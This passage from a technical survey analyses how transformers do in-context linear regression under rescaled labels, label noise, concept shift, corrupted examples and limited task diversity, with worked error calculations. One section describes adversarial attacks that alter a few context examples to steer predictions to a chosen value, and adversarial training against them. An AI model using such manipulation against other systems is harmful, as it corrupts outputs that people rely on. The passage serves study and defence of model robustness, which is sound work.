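A much simpler repair that should also work is to divide the context labels by some measure of their size, run the transformer, and multiply its prediction by the same number. If all the labels grow tenfold, so does the divisor, so the transformer receives the same prompt as before and the final prediction grows tenfold. This makes the combined method scale equivariant, even though the transformer itself is not.

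Naim and colleagues tried this and report in an appendix that it helped at large scales but made predictions worse in and near the training range. At scale 1 the error rose from 0.000009 to 0.10, nearly a quarter of the error of predicting zero. If the divisor is proportional to the context labels, the error at any other scale σ can be calculated as 0.10σ². This gives 0.9 at scale 3, worse than the ordinary model's 0.62, but 1.6 at scale 4 and 10 at scale 10, better than the ordinary model's 1.95 and 27.

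Normalization stops the normalized error from rising with scale, but the error is already high at scale 1. The researchers conclude that large label values cannot be the only reason for the failure. However, the error at scale 1 seems to come from the normalization itself, and it would be there without any shift.

The appendix does not specify how label size was measured or whether the model was retrained, so the source of this drawback is uncertain. Some obvious measures of size would produce unfamiliar prompts. For example, the labels of f(x) = 0.1x + 0.8 have a standard deviation of only about 0.06, and dividing by it gives labels near 14, seven times the largest label in training. Dividing by the root mean square avoids this but can fail on short prompts. If f(x) = x and the first two inputs are 0.02 and −0.01, the divisor is about 0.016, and the normalized answer for a query of 0.8 is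 about 51. A model trained on normalized prompts might learn to handle such cases, so the experiment does not rule out normalization as a fix.

### Wider training ranges and the loss of precision

Transformers trained on larger numbers start to fail at larger values. The linear study presented this as a trade-off in which widening the training range makes a transformer more general but less precise. The polynomial study shows the size of the effect using degree-1 models trained with inputs and coefficients between −a and a, all tested on inputs between −1 and 1.

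| Training range | Error at coefficient scale 1 | Error at coefficient scale 10 | Typical error at scale 1 as a share of a typical training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 27 | 0.5% |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.1% |
| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 1.1% |
| ±100 | 2,218 | 2,093 | 1.4% |

The last column, calculated from the others, compares root mean square values. Widening the range a hundredfold multiplies the squared error by more than 200 million but changes the precision relative to the training labels by only a factor of three. With a range of ±100, a typical training label is about 3,300, so an error of 47 adds very little to the training loss even though it makes predictions for small functions useless. The dilemma may come partly from training on squared error, which puts little pressure on a model to be precise about small labels when large ones are common. Naim and colleagues likewise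 do not treat the failure at ±100 as evidence of an architectural limit.

Precision depended on more than the number of training examples in the tested range. The linear study compared a model trained for 100,000 steps on the range ±1 with one trained for 500,000 steps on ±5, so that both saw about the same number of inputs between −1 and 1. The difference in precision remained.

A model can also fail when the numbers are no larger than in training. Naim and colleagues trained a degree-1 model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, which have the same range of absolute values. Its error rose sharply as soon as the inputs entered the new interval.

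### Comparison with the milder result from 2022

When Garg and colleagues tripled the weights, their model's error was at most 2.8% of the error from predicting zero, much less than the 15% Naim and colleagues found for degree-1 polynomials at scale 3. But Garg and colleagues' 2022 model had 20-dimensional inputs and no constant term, and its error was measured on prompts with 40 examples, while Naim and colleagues averaged over all lengths from two examples upwards. It is also uncertain how the 2022 errors were normalized, and under the other possible normalization the figure is only 0.3%.

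The training distribution probably matters most. Uniform coefficients put a hard limit on the training labels, and at scale 3 about 36% of the correct answers lie beyond it. Normal distributions have no such limit, and tripling the weights in the 2022 study pushed only about 1% of labels beyond the largest values likely in training.

The linear study supports this explanation with results from one-dimensional models trained on normally distributed inputs and coefficients. At scale 3, the 12-layer model's error was about 1.6% of the error from predicting zero, within the range of the 2022 figures, but at scale 10 it was 37%. The number of dimensions therefore seems to matter less than how far the test labels go beyond the training labels, and the 2022 tests stopped at a factor of three.

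The same experiment shows how much scale equivariance helps at large scales. Averaging the labels of the three nearest examples, a crude but scale-equivariant method, had an error of 0.14 at scale 2, while the 12-layer transformer's error was almost zero. At scale 10, the averaging method's error was 4, compared with 73.5 for the 12-layer transformer and 64.6 for an 18-layer one.

### A nonlinear test in ten dimensions

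Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on random neural networks with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units to check whether the failure was limited to functions of one variable. They drew each input coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 and used prompts with up to 100 examples. This model was much less accurate to begin with, with a normalized error of 0.23 on ordinary prompts.

As in the 2022 tests, rescaling the inputs did more harm than rescaling the function. Multiplying the labels by 10 raised the normalized error to 0.79, while tripling the inputs was enough to raise it to 0.77. The random networks had no constant terms and used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so tripling their inputs exactly triples their outputs. A learner that used this property could divide the inputs and labels by three, solve an ordinary training problem and multiply the answer by three.

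The researchers also found boundary values here when they held 40 ordinary examples fixed and moved the query outwards along each coordinate axis. The correct answer grows in proportion to the distance, but the predictions settled at finite values, which differed between axes and between the two directions along the same axis.

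## Noisy and corrupted labels

Random errors in the labels change which prediction is best, whereas multiplying every label in a prompt by ten still leaves a linear function that fits them all exactly. As derived earlier, the best predictor for noisy labels is ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the noise and τ² is the variance of each weight.

### Models trained on noisy labels

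The models that Akyürek and colleagues trained on noisy linear functions of 8 inputs matched this penalty for every combination of σ² and τ² tested. The comparison covered only prompts with fewer than 8 examples, too few to determine the weights, so different methods can give quite different answers. The researchers tried a limited set of penalties, which limits how precisely the match is known.

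A model can also resemble ridge regression for reasons unrelated to noise. Models with two to four layers did so even when the labels had no noise, and only those with eight or more layers matched least squares. Increasing width had a similar effect to increasing depth. Small models probably resemble ridge regression because they can't finish the least-squares calculation. An iterative method that stops early leaves the weights too small in directions where the inputs hardly vary, much as ridge regression's penalty does.

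*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that, with label noise of standard deviation 0.1, the error fell from layer to layer at a rate that matched Newton's method for inverting XᵀX + λI. Newton's method needs far fewer steps than gradient descent because, once it is close to the inverse, each step roughly squares the remaining error.

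### The error peak of a model trained on exact labels

In the noise test described earlier, the model that Garg and colleagues had trained on exact labels showed the same error peak as least squares, near 20 examples, which is the number of input dimensions. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 would have been the best method for that test.

The peak comes from directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Let s be the singular value of X for one such direction, which measures the combined size of the inputs along it. To find the weight in that direction, least squares divides the matching part of the labels by s, so noise of size 1 causes an error of 1/s. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, the smallest s is typically about 0.12, so the error is about 8, although the weight itself is usually about 1. With 40 examples, the smallest s is about 2 and the error about 0.5. Ridge regression with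 a penalty of 1 multiplies the noise by s/(s² + 1) instead of 1/s, and this factor is never more than 1/2.

The expected normalized error of least squares after k examples is

1 − k/20 + k/(20(19 − k)) for k up to 18, and 1/(k − 21) for k of 22 or more.

In the first formula, 1 − k/20 is the error from directions that the examples do not cover, and the rest comes from noise. The table compares these values with approximate ones for ridge regression. Both sets of values leave out noise in the query's own label.

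| Examples | Least squares | Ridge regression, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 20 | no finite average | 0.21 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.047 |

The double descent peak discussed here depends on the number of examples in a single test prompt. The term usually describes what happens as a model gains parameters, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that researchers knew of that effect decades before modern deep learning. Transformers can also show double descent as the number of training prompts grows. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024), the error peaks when that number is proportional to the square of the input dimension.

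The training loss did not favor this peak, so the peak is evidence that the model uses a general fitting procedure that also amplifies noise in directions where the inputs hardly vary. The nearest-neighbour and averaging methods would not produce the peak, nor would ridge regression with a substantial penalty. Gradient descent would also produce it if run for enough steps, so the peak does not single out one algorithm.

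Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) did not reproduce the peak in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, although they used the same network size and number of dimensions. They report that the transformer's error kept falling near 20 examples, where the error of least squares was large. Their model may have fit the examples less exactly. They describe a dataset of 10,000 prompts, while the 2022 model trained on 32 million. Even a slight tendency to shrink the weights would flatten the peak. With an effective penalty of 0.1, for example, noise of size 1 in a direction with s = 0.12 would cause an error of about 1 instead of 8. The height of the peak should therefore vary between models that are almost equally accurate on exact labels.

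Cheng and colleagues also estimated how much of each of six kinds of noise their model could tolerate before its accuracy dropped noticeably. The limit for σ was 0.45 for normally distributed noise but only 0.23 for multiplicative noise, which multiplies each label by 1 plus a random number. They conclude that transformers may generalize poorly to multiplicative noise. However, σ for multiplicative noise is relative to the size of the label. A typical label is about 4.5, so multiplicative noise with σ = 0.23 changes labels by about 1, more than twice as much as normal noise at its limit.

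Models trained with substantial noise did much better than those trained with little or none when the test noise had a standard deviation above 0.5. On exact labels, noisy training barely affected the larger models' accuracy but made the smallest model less accurate. Ridge regression would also lose little accuracy, since a penalty of 1 adds only about 0.004 to the normalized error with 40 exact examples.

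A model can fit wrong labels exactly and still predict well. With 12 noisy examples, least squares fits all of them and does almost as well as ridge regression. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for classification, where a model given 20% flipped context labels reproduced the wrong labels but still classified new inputs with perfect accuracy. Noise may also change the learned procedure less in classification than in regression. When Lutz and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels with random wrong classes, the trained weights had almost the same structure as without noise.

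### Inferring the noise level from the prompt

A model trained on one noise level can use a fixed ridge penalty. If the level varies between prompts, the model has to infer the right penalty from the examples. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with linear functions of 20 inputs and noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. Each weight had a variance of 1/20, so the best penalties were 0.2 and 5.

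With 20 examples, choosing the wrong penalty would more than double the expected normalized error. A penalty of 5 on the less noisy prompts would raise it from about 0.1 to 0.26, and a penalty of 0.2 on the noisier prompts would raise it from about 0.4 to 1.2, which is worse than always predicting zero.

A GPT-2 model trained on two noise levels came close to the best ridge predictor for each at every prompt length. With 20 examples, it did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Models trained on only one noise level were nearly optimal at that level but worse at the other.

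A prompt contains information about its own noise level, which the Bayes predictor uses. Given the inputs and a noise variance σ², the labels follow a normal distribution with covariance τ²XXᵀ + σ²I. Comparing the likelihood of the observed labels under each candidate variance gives a probability for each noise level. The best prediction is the average of the ridge predictions for these noise levels, weighted by their probabilities.

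Bai and colleagues proved that a transformer can get close to this optimum with a simpler procedure:

1. Split the examples into a fitting set and a validation set.
2. Run ridge regression on the fitting set with each of K penalties.
3. Measure the error of each result on the validation set.
4. Combine the predictions of those with nearly the lowest error.

For large problems, the number of layers the construction needs grows with the logarithm of the prompt length N, and the number of attention heads is proportional to K. Its expected error exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times (log K / N)^(1/3). The theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiments do not establish that trained models use a validation set.

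Transformers without softmax attention can also have this ability. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) trained models with up to seven linear-attention layers on prompts with mixed noise levels. As the range of noise levels widened, the models clearly outperformed ridge-based baselines, even though the baselines could invert matrices directly.

Bai and colleagues tested only noise levels that had appeared in training. Their results therefore show that a model can choose among familiar penalties, but not that it would find the right one for an unfamiliar noise level. The same mechanism can in principle choose between methods for sparse and dense functions, which a later section covers.

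### When the query follows a different rule

*Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) studies prompts in which, unlike those discussed so far, the examples and the query follow different functions. The labels in the context come from a weight vector w, while the correct answer for the query comes from another vector, v. This differs from task shift, in which the weight vector is new but the same for the whole prompt.

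More examples can then make predictions worse. With no examples, the best guess is zero, and its expected squared error is ‖v‖² for standard normal queries. With unlimited examples, the model learns w, and the error is ‖w − v‖². If κ = ‖v‖/‖w‖ and θ is the angle between v and w, the two errors are κ² and 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ² in units of ‖w‖². Learning w therefore reduces the error only if κ cos θ is greater than 1/2.

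With exact labels, we can also calculate the error between these extremes. After k examples in d dimensions, least squares has found the projection of w onto the span of the inputs, which on average contains a fraction k/d of its squared length. The expected error is

κ² + (k/d)(1 − 2κ cos θ), for k up to d.

Each example therefore changes the error by the same amount. If v is perpendicular to w and equally long, the error rises from 1 to 2 as the prompt gets longer. If they are equally long but 60 degrees apart, it stays at 1. If v points in the same direction as w but is 0.3 times as long, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.49.

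Nguyen and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on about a million linear tasks with 32 inputs and a little label noise. During training, the examples and the query always followed the same rule. At test time, they either shortened or rotated the weight vector for the query. The transformer's errors agreed closely with their theory for ridge regression. Longer prompts lowered the error when the change to the rule was small, but raised it when the change was large.

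The transformer learns the rule behind its examples more and more accurately, but the query follows a different rule, and nothing in the prompt indicates the change. Least squares would make the same mistake. Double descent cannot explain the error, because the theory uses the ridge penalty that is best for ordinary prompts, which removes the error peak.

If some inputs vary more than others, a learner needs fewer examples to find the weights of the high-variance inputs. If only those weights change for the query, the first examples can raise the error, and later ones lower it as the learner finds the remaining weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving half the inputs a tenth of the variance of the rest. Transformers trained on inputs of equal variance had a much larger temporary rise in error than ridge regression. Transformers trained on the uneven inputs closely followed a version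 of ridge regression that adjusts the penalty to each input's variance and has no such rise.

### Deliberately corrupted examples

Random noise partly averages out over many examples, but an attacker can choose errors that all push the prediction the same way. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied attacks that change a few context examples to make the model output a chosen value. Their prompts had 40 examples with 20 inputs each. (*How Private is Your Attention?* (2025) considers a different attack, in which someone corrupts the training prompts.)

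An attacker can provably make the one-layer linear transformer described earlier produce any output by changing one example. The attacker can keep an ordinary input and choose its label, or keep any non-zero label and choose the input. This works because the layer adds up each example's label times its input, and no term in the sum has a size limit.

Least squares has the same weakness when the attacker controls a label, because its prediction is also linear in the labels, and it is more sensitive than the linear layer. With 40 examples, changing a typical label by 1 moves the least-squares prediction by about 0.16 and the layer's by about 0.07. To move the prediction by 4.5, the size of a typical label, the attacker would have to change one label by about 28 for least squares and 61 for the layer.

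Changing a single input can again move the linear layer's prediction to any value. If the other 39 examples are exact, the least-squares prediction can only reach values between roughly −15 and 15, because the correct examples limit the effect of an extreme input. But that range still includes almost every answer that would be normal for such a prompt.

Anwar and colleagues used gradient-based optimization to find the most effective changes to the prompts of GPT-2 models. Each attack tried to move the prediction to the answer that an unrelated weight vector would give. Changing one input was usually enough to bring an eight-layer model's prediction very close to that answer, but attacks on labels generally needed several changes. The models' limited response to large labels, described in the previous section, may explain the difference, although the researchers did not test this. Longer prompts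 helped when the number of corrupted examples was fixed, but not when their proportion was fixed.

Training on attacked prompts made the models much more robust. Models trained against three corrupted examples also resisted attacks that corrupted seven. Starting this training from scratch or after ordinary training made little difference. Models trained against label attacks lost a moderate amount of accuracy on clean prompts, and those trained against input attacks lost a small amount.

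The attacks also provide evidence about which algorithm the models use. If two models compute the same function, an attack designed for one should produce the same output from the other. Attacks designed for the linear layer increased the GPT-2 models' errors but did not produce the chosen outputs. Attacks designed for GPT-2 models led to very different predictions from least squares, especially when the target was far from the correct answer. Attacks transferred well between models that differed only in their random seed when the models had three or six layers, but poorly when they had more.

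These results count against the claim that the transformers compute least squares on arbitrary prompts. They are compatible with the double-descent result, because random noise tests a model's average behavior, while an attack is optimized to find the prompts on which a particular model is weakest. Two good approximations to least squares could have different weak points. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their tests whether the models use different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

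They found no consistent benefit from extra layers. However, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Li and coauthors that deeper transformers are more robust to such attacks. It also cites 2025 work by Fu and coauthors, in which training against short adversarial additions to the prompt improved robustness to longer ones.

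Kumano's own theorems concern a classification problem in which the examples are clean and the attacker changes the query. The inputs of the two classes are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and each task rotates them differently. Before this rotation, the best classifier under attack has the weight vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. Here τ depends on the size of the attack and is zero when there is none; it is not a weight variance. The formula resembles ridge regression, with τ as the penalty.

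A sufficiently deep linear transformer trained on attacked queries learns to apply this rule to new tasks. Its error under attack approaches the minimum possible as the numbers of training tasks and context examples grow. A model trained only on clean queries does not reach this minimum, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean queries, and robust prediction needs more examples than standard prediction to get equally close to its own optimum.

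## Linear tasks that were not in training

Garg and colleagues drew a fresh weight vector for every training prompt, so a new weight vector at test time was hardly a distribution shift. Some later researchers trained on a fixed list of weight vectors, while others drew an unlimited number of new ones from only part of the space. Both groups report results in terms of task diversity, but the first group means the number of training tasks and the second means how much of the space they cover. Each kind of diversity has its own threshold, and the thresholds behave differently.

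### Training on a fixed list

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear functions of 8 inputs, with up to 16 examples per prompt and label noise of variance σ² = 0.25. Before training, they drew M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training prompt used one vector from this list, with new inputs and new noise. The longest list had 2²⁰ vectors, about a million. The researchers tested the models on weight vectors from the list and on new ones drawn from the same distribution.

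They compared the models with two reference predictors. For new tasks, the best predictor is ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25. For tasks from the list, the best is the list predictor, the weighted average of listed tasks described earlier. Its weight vector is

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / (2σ²)),

where the inner sum runs over the examples in the prompt.

The list predictor can make large errors on a new task. Suppose the list holds only the weight vectors (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the true weights are (3, 0). The first example has input (1, 1) and label 3, which both vectors fit. The second has input (1, 0) and label 3, which (2, 1) misses by 1 and (0, 3) misses by 3. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to (2, 1), and the prediction for the query (4, 1) is 9, although the correct answer is 12. Least squares finds (3, 0) from these two examples, but the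 list predictor can't reach it with any number of examples, because no weighted average of (2, 1) and (0, 3) equals (3, 0).

### From the list predictor to ridge regression

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the standard 8-layer model behaved like the list predictor. It was almost optimal on listed tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to do much better than the list predictor on new tasks and somewhat worse on listed ones. With enough training tasks, it was about as accurate as ridge regression on both.

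To find where the change happens, the researchers gave the models more prompts from the same list of tasks by increasing the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra data moved the predictions away from ridge regression, as one would expect if repetition encourages memorization. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold. Lack of exposure to the list can't easily explain the reversal, since even the smallest training runs supplied about 3,900 prompts for each of the 32,768 tasks.

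A list of that length does not cover the space densely either. Using the closest of 32,768 random vectors in place of a new one typically gives a normalized error of about 0.1, while ridge regression with 15 examples gives an error below 0.04. Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the model might be remembering the list imprecisely, by replacing each vector in the list predictor with a small normal distribution around it and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

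Another test used new tasks halfway between two listed ones. A model trained on 32 tasks did no better than the list predictor. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the list predictor but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

The threshold grew only moderately with the number of inputs, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 inputs to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, with the noise scaled in proportion to the labels. By comparison, the number of tasks needed to cover the space densely would grow exponentially. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed close to ridge regression in all three cases, while the list predictor moved further from it as the number of inputs rose.

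### Why success on new tasks requires a higher training loss

Because the labels are noisy, any task in the training list could have produced any prompt. The list predictor is therefore defined on every prompt, including those from new tasks, and has a lower expected training loss than any other predictor. A model that minimized the loss perfectly would make the same mistakes as the list predictor on new tasks. Any model that avoids those mistakes must have a higher training loss, and the models above the threshold do have a higher loss.

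The paper calls their in-context learning "non-Bayesian" in this sense. Their predictions are still close to those of a Bayes predictor, but its prior is the normal distribution that produced the list instead of the list. The result was similar when the researchers drew the list from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Above the threshold, the model approached the best predictor for that distribution.

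Something other than the loss must keep the models from fitting the list. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, lowered the threshold but made the models less accurate. Making a small 4-layer model deeper or wider raised its threshold, while widening the standard model had no effect. Both changes in the threshold fit the idea that using the list takes a more complex network than ridge regression does, so that limiting complexity favors the general solution.

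### Whether the general solution lasts

Below the threshold, longer training does bring the model back to the list predictor, as might be expected if the loss always favors it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained 2-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of up to 2¹⁵ tasks. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the error on new tasks first fell as the model approached ridge regression, then rose as it specialized in its list. They call this "transient ridge" and credit Panwar and coauthors with observing it in 2024.

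Carroll and colleagues included the same first task in every list so they could compare all the models on prompts that were ordinary for each. They recorded each model's predictions on 512 such prompts throughout training and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions changed. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression and the list predictor, although neither was an input to the analysis. The first two directions explained only 27.5% of the variance, so they leave out much of how the predictions changed.

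They explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the advantage of a more accurate solution grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that amount. The theory can therefore favor a simple solution early and a more accurate but more complex one later. Estimates of the models' complexity during training supported this account.

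Nobody has seen the reversal above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained their 4-layer model for 2 million steps, four times the usual number, and its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. For most numbers of training tasks M up to 2¹⁰, the step at which the model was closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks should only about double it. With more tasks than that, the model kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended, past the step at which this pattern predicted it would be closest.

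The break in the pattern is good evidence that slow training is not the only cause, but it doesn't show that the general solution is permanent. The list predictor has the lower loss for any finite list, and the trade-off described by Carroll and colleagues would favor it after enough training. The gap in loss shrinks as the list grows, so the switch to the list predictor could take far longer than anyone has trained these models.

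### The threshold for linear attention

A single linear attention layer also has a threshold, but a much lower one. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* measures memorization as the gap between a model's error on new tasks and its error on tasks from the training list. As the list grows, the layer's gap at first resembles the list predictor's, then starts to fall sharply when the number of tasks roughly equals the number of input dimensions.

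This happens because the layer stores a single matrix, which depends on the training tasks essentially through the average of wwᵀ. If there are fewer tasks than dimensions, the tasks have no variance in some directions, and the layer never learns to use those directions. A longer list of tasks spans the whole space. The layer can't store individual tasks, so it can't specialize much further.

For 8 inputs, this would put the threshold near 8 tasks, about 2,000 times lower than for the 8-layer transformer. The theory therefore explains how a model can generalize from a finite list of tasks, but not why a deep transformer needs so many more of them. Unlike the linear layer, the deep model can represent the list predictor.

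### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues studied how much of the task space the training tasks covered, rather than how many training tasks there were. Their 10-layer transformers learned linear functions of 10 inputs with weight vectors of length 1. The training vectors came from a spherical cap of half-angle φ around a fixed pole. They trained 12 models, with φ from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and tested each on 5-degree-wide bands all the way to the opposite pole. The models predicted the last label from 49 examples, far more than the 10 needed to determine a linear function when labels are exact.

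When φ was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap but were less accurate outside it. From about 120 degrees upwards, their errors were similarly low at all test angles. With label noise of variance 0.25, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees. Both thresholds are approximate because the training angles were 15 degrees apart.

A cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere in 10 dimensions, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator. In 3 dimensions it covers only 75%, yet the transition was again near 120 degrees, so the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered. The transition was also the same in models with 2, 3 and 10 layers. By contrast, the threshold for the number of tasks rises with dimension and, in small models, with depth.

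Reversing the sign of every label changes the task from w to −w and should reverse the prediction, so a model that fully used this symmetry would need to train only on tasks from one hemisphere. The transformers trained on hemispheres didn't learn the symmetry, just as other models in the same study failed to use the corresponding symmetry when their inputs came from a cap.

The models performed better on shorter weight vectors. Those trained on caps of at least 45 degrees also handled vectors shorter than 1 from the same range of directions, although every training vector had length 1. Similar transitions occurred in other problems. In classification with a linear boundary, the transition was at about 135 degrees. For small nonlinear networks, it was at about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how the parameters were drawn.

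### The advantage of specializing

Training on small caps made models more accurate than least squares on short prompts from the same cap. With φ = 15 degrees, always predicting with the cap's average vector would give an expected normalized error of about 0.055 without any examples, whereas least squares has an error of 0.1 after nine examples. The advantage shrinks for larger caps. For a hemisphere, the average vector alone gives an error of 0.93.

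On long prompts, however, the 15-degree model did worse than least squares, even inside its cap. The models trained on large caps resembled least squares at every length, except that their errors did not drop to zero after 10 examples.

Specialization also happens in stages. Early in training on a 45-degree cap, the model's loss closely followed that of a second model whose inputs were set to zero except for their component along the pole. The first model therefore seems to start by treating every task as roughly the pole, and to learn the differences between tasks later.

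### Number and coverage together

To study both kinds of diversity, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models, four for each combination of the 12 cap sizes and a number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. They measured error inside the cap and near the opposite pole, at 175 degrees. For the second measurement, they divided the squared error by 4, the largest value it can take when the true and estimated vectors both have length 1. Always predicting zero would score 0.25 on this scale, so their cutoff for good performance, 0.01, corresponds to a normalized error of 0.04.

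The models fell into three groups. Those trained on too few tasks did badly on new tasks, even inside their own cap. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap did well only inside it, and those trained on many tasks from a large cap did well across the sphere. The boundary for success near the opposite pole ran diagonally across the diagram, so the outcome there depends on both the number of tasks and the angle of the cap.

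These models generalized with 2,048 tasks or fewer, while the earlier threshold for 8 inputs was above 16,000, but the two figures measure different things. Goddard and colleagues tested whether the error was below a fixed cutoff. The earlier threshold is the number of tasks at which more training data starts to favor ridge regression. Models trained on far fewer tasks than that already did much better than the list predictor on new tasks.

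### Whether the Bayes predictor can leave the cap

Goddard and colleagues argue that their general models beat the best Bayesian predictor for the cap on tasks outside it. That predictor averages the weight vectors in the cap, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. They state that this average must lie in the cap, so on an outside task the predictor can do no better than the nearest vector in the cap.

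That step is wrong because the average of several points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, not on it. For instance, if two vectors on opposite sides of the cap's rim are equally likely, their average lies midway between them and can be much closer to the target than either vector.

The correct limit is easy to calculate. The possible averages form the cap's convex hull, which is the part of the solid unit ball whose component along the pole is at least cos φ. For φ = 120 degrees, that component can't go below −0.5. A target at 175 degrees has a component of cos 175° = −0.996 along the pole and 0.087 perpendicular to it. The nearest point of the hull has the same perpendicular component and a component of −0.5 along the pole, so the smallest possible squared error is

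(0.996 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

The nearest vector in the cap itself is 55 degrees from the target, so its squared distance from the target is 2 − 2 cos 55° = 0.85. With standard normal queries, the expected squared error equals the squared distance, and always predicting zero gives an expected squared error of 1.

| Half-angle of the training cap | Error of the nearest vector in the cap | Smallest error for any average |
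|---|---|---|
| 45° | 3.29 | 2.90 |
| 90° | 1.83 | 0.99 |
| 120° | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 150° | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The main conclusion still holds for caps near the transition. If a model trained on a 120-degree cap meets the cutoff of 0.04, its error is less than a sixth of the smallest error possible for the Bayes predictor. The comparison is less convincing for smaller caps. Goddard and colleagues report that models trained on caps of 45 degrees or more already generalize to some extent, because their errors are below those of the nearest vector in the cap. But for a hemisphere, the nearest vector's error is 1.83, and a model that always predicted zero would also have an error below that.

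The Bayes predictor also usually does worse than the limit of 0.25. For the 135-degree cap with noisy labels, the limit is 0.08, only slightly above the 0.066 that least squares would get with 49 examples. But a rough calculation that treats the example inputs as evenly spread puts the Bayes predictor's error near 0.45. Most of its weight goes to vectors near one part of the rim, and label noise largely determines which part, so the averaging helps only a little.

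When the labels are exact, no vector inside the cap fits 49 examples from a task outside it, so training can never produce such a prompt and the Bayes formula gives zero divided by zero. Adding a little noise and letting it shrink to zero makes the posterior concentrate on the vector in the cap that fits best. The error is then at least 0.85, the same figure as in the paper, but for a different reason.

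However, with exact labels and at least 10 examples, that answer has no lower training loss than least squares, which predicts every training prompt perfectly. A model can therefore solve tasks outside the cap without losing accuracy on long training prompts. Goddard and colleagues attribute their models' success to a failure to fit the Bayes solution, but for long prompts that explanation holds only when the labels are noisy.

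### Subspaces and the angles between them

In the subspace theory introduced earlier, the error of a linear layer trained on one subspace grows with the angle between that subspace and the test tasks. Kwon, Xu and colleagues also prove in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* that training on two subspaces removes this dependence.

Half the training tasks come from one r-dimensional subspace and half from another perpendicular to it. The test tasks come from a subspace θ degrees from the first and 90 − θ degrees from the second. For angles strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, these tasks have zero probability in training. With long prompts, the linear layer still predicts them as accurately as the noise allows, whatever the angle. In experiments with 20 inputs and r = 5, the error of both the linear layer and a 6-layer GPT-2 model came close to zero at every angle tested.

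The proof uses the fact that, after training on long prompts, the layer's matrix is the projection onto the span of all the training tasks, which here has 2r dimensions. Every vector between the two subspaces is a sum of a vector from each, so it lies in this span and the projection leaves it unchanged. The same argument works for any number of perpendicular subspaces.

Shorter prompts leave some error. To guarantee an error less than δ above the noise, the theorem requires more than

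(2(r + σ²) + 1)(r/δ − 1)

examples in each training prompt, and at least as many at test time. For r = 5 and exact labels, an error of 10% of that from predicting zero requires 100 examples, and an error of 1% requires 1,090.

The linear layer succeeds here partly because it is too simple to fully learn the training distribution. With noisy labels, the Bayes predictor for the training tasks would use the fact that each one lies in a single subspace. For a test task at 45 degrees, it would fit the examples separately in each subspace and average the two fits, weighted by their probabilities. Each fit recovers only one of the task's two components, so the normalized error would stay between 1/4 and 1/2 however long the prompt was. Here again, failing to match the Bayes predictor helps on new tasks. The experiments used exact labels, so they don't show whether GPT-2 would also beat the Bayes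 predictor when labels are noisy.

The follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, shows that training on several subspaces helps only within their span. If the combined training subspaces have q dimensions and the test subspace is at an angle θ to all of them, the squared error exceeds the noise by q sin²θ. The errors of GPT-2 models approached the same values. Training is also faster when the subspaces share some directions. The layer learns the shared directions first, because they appear in more of the tasks, and then learns the rest quickly.

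### Why a cap can succeed where a subspace fails

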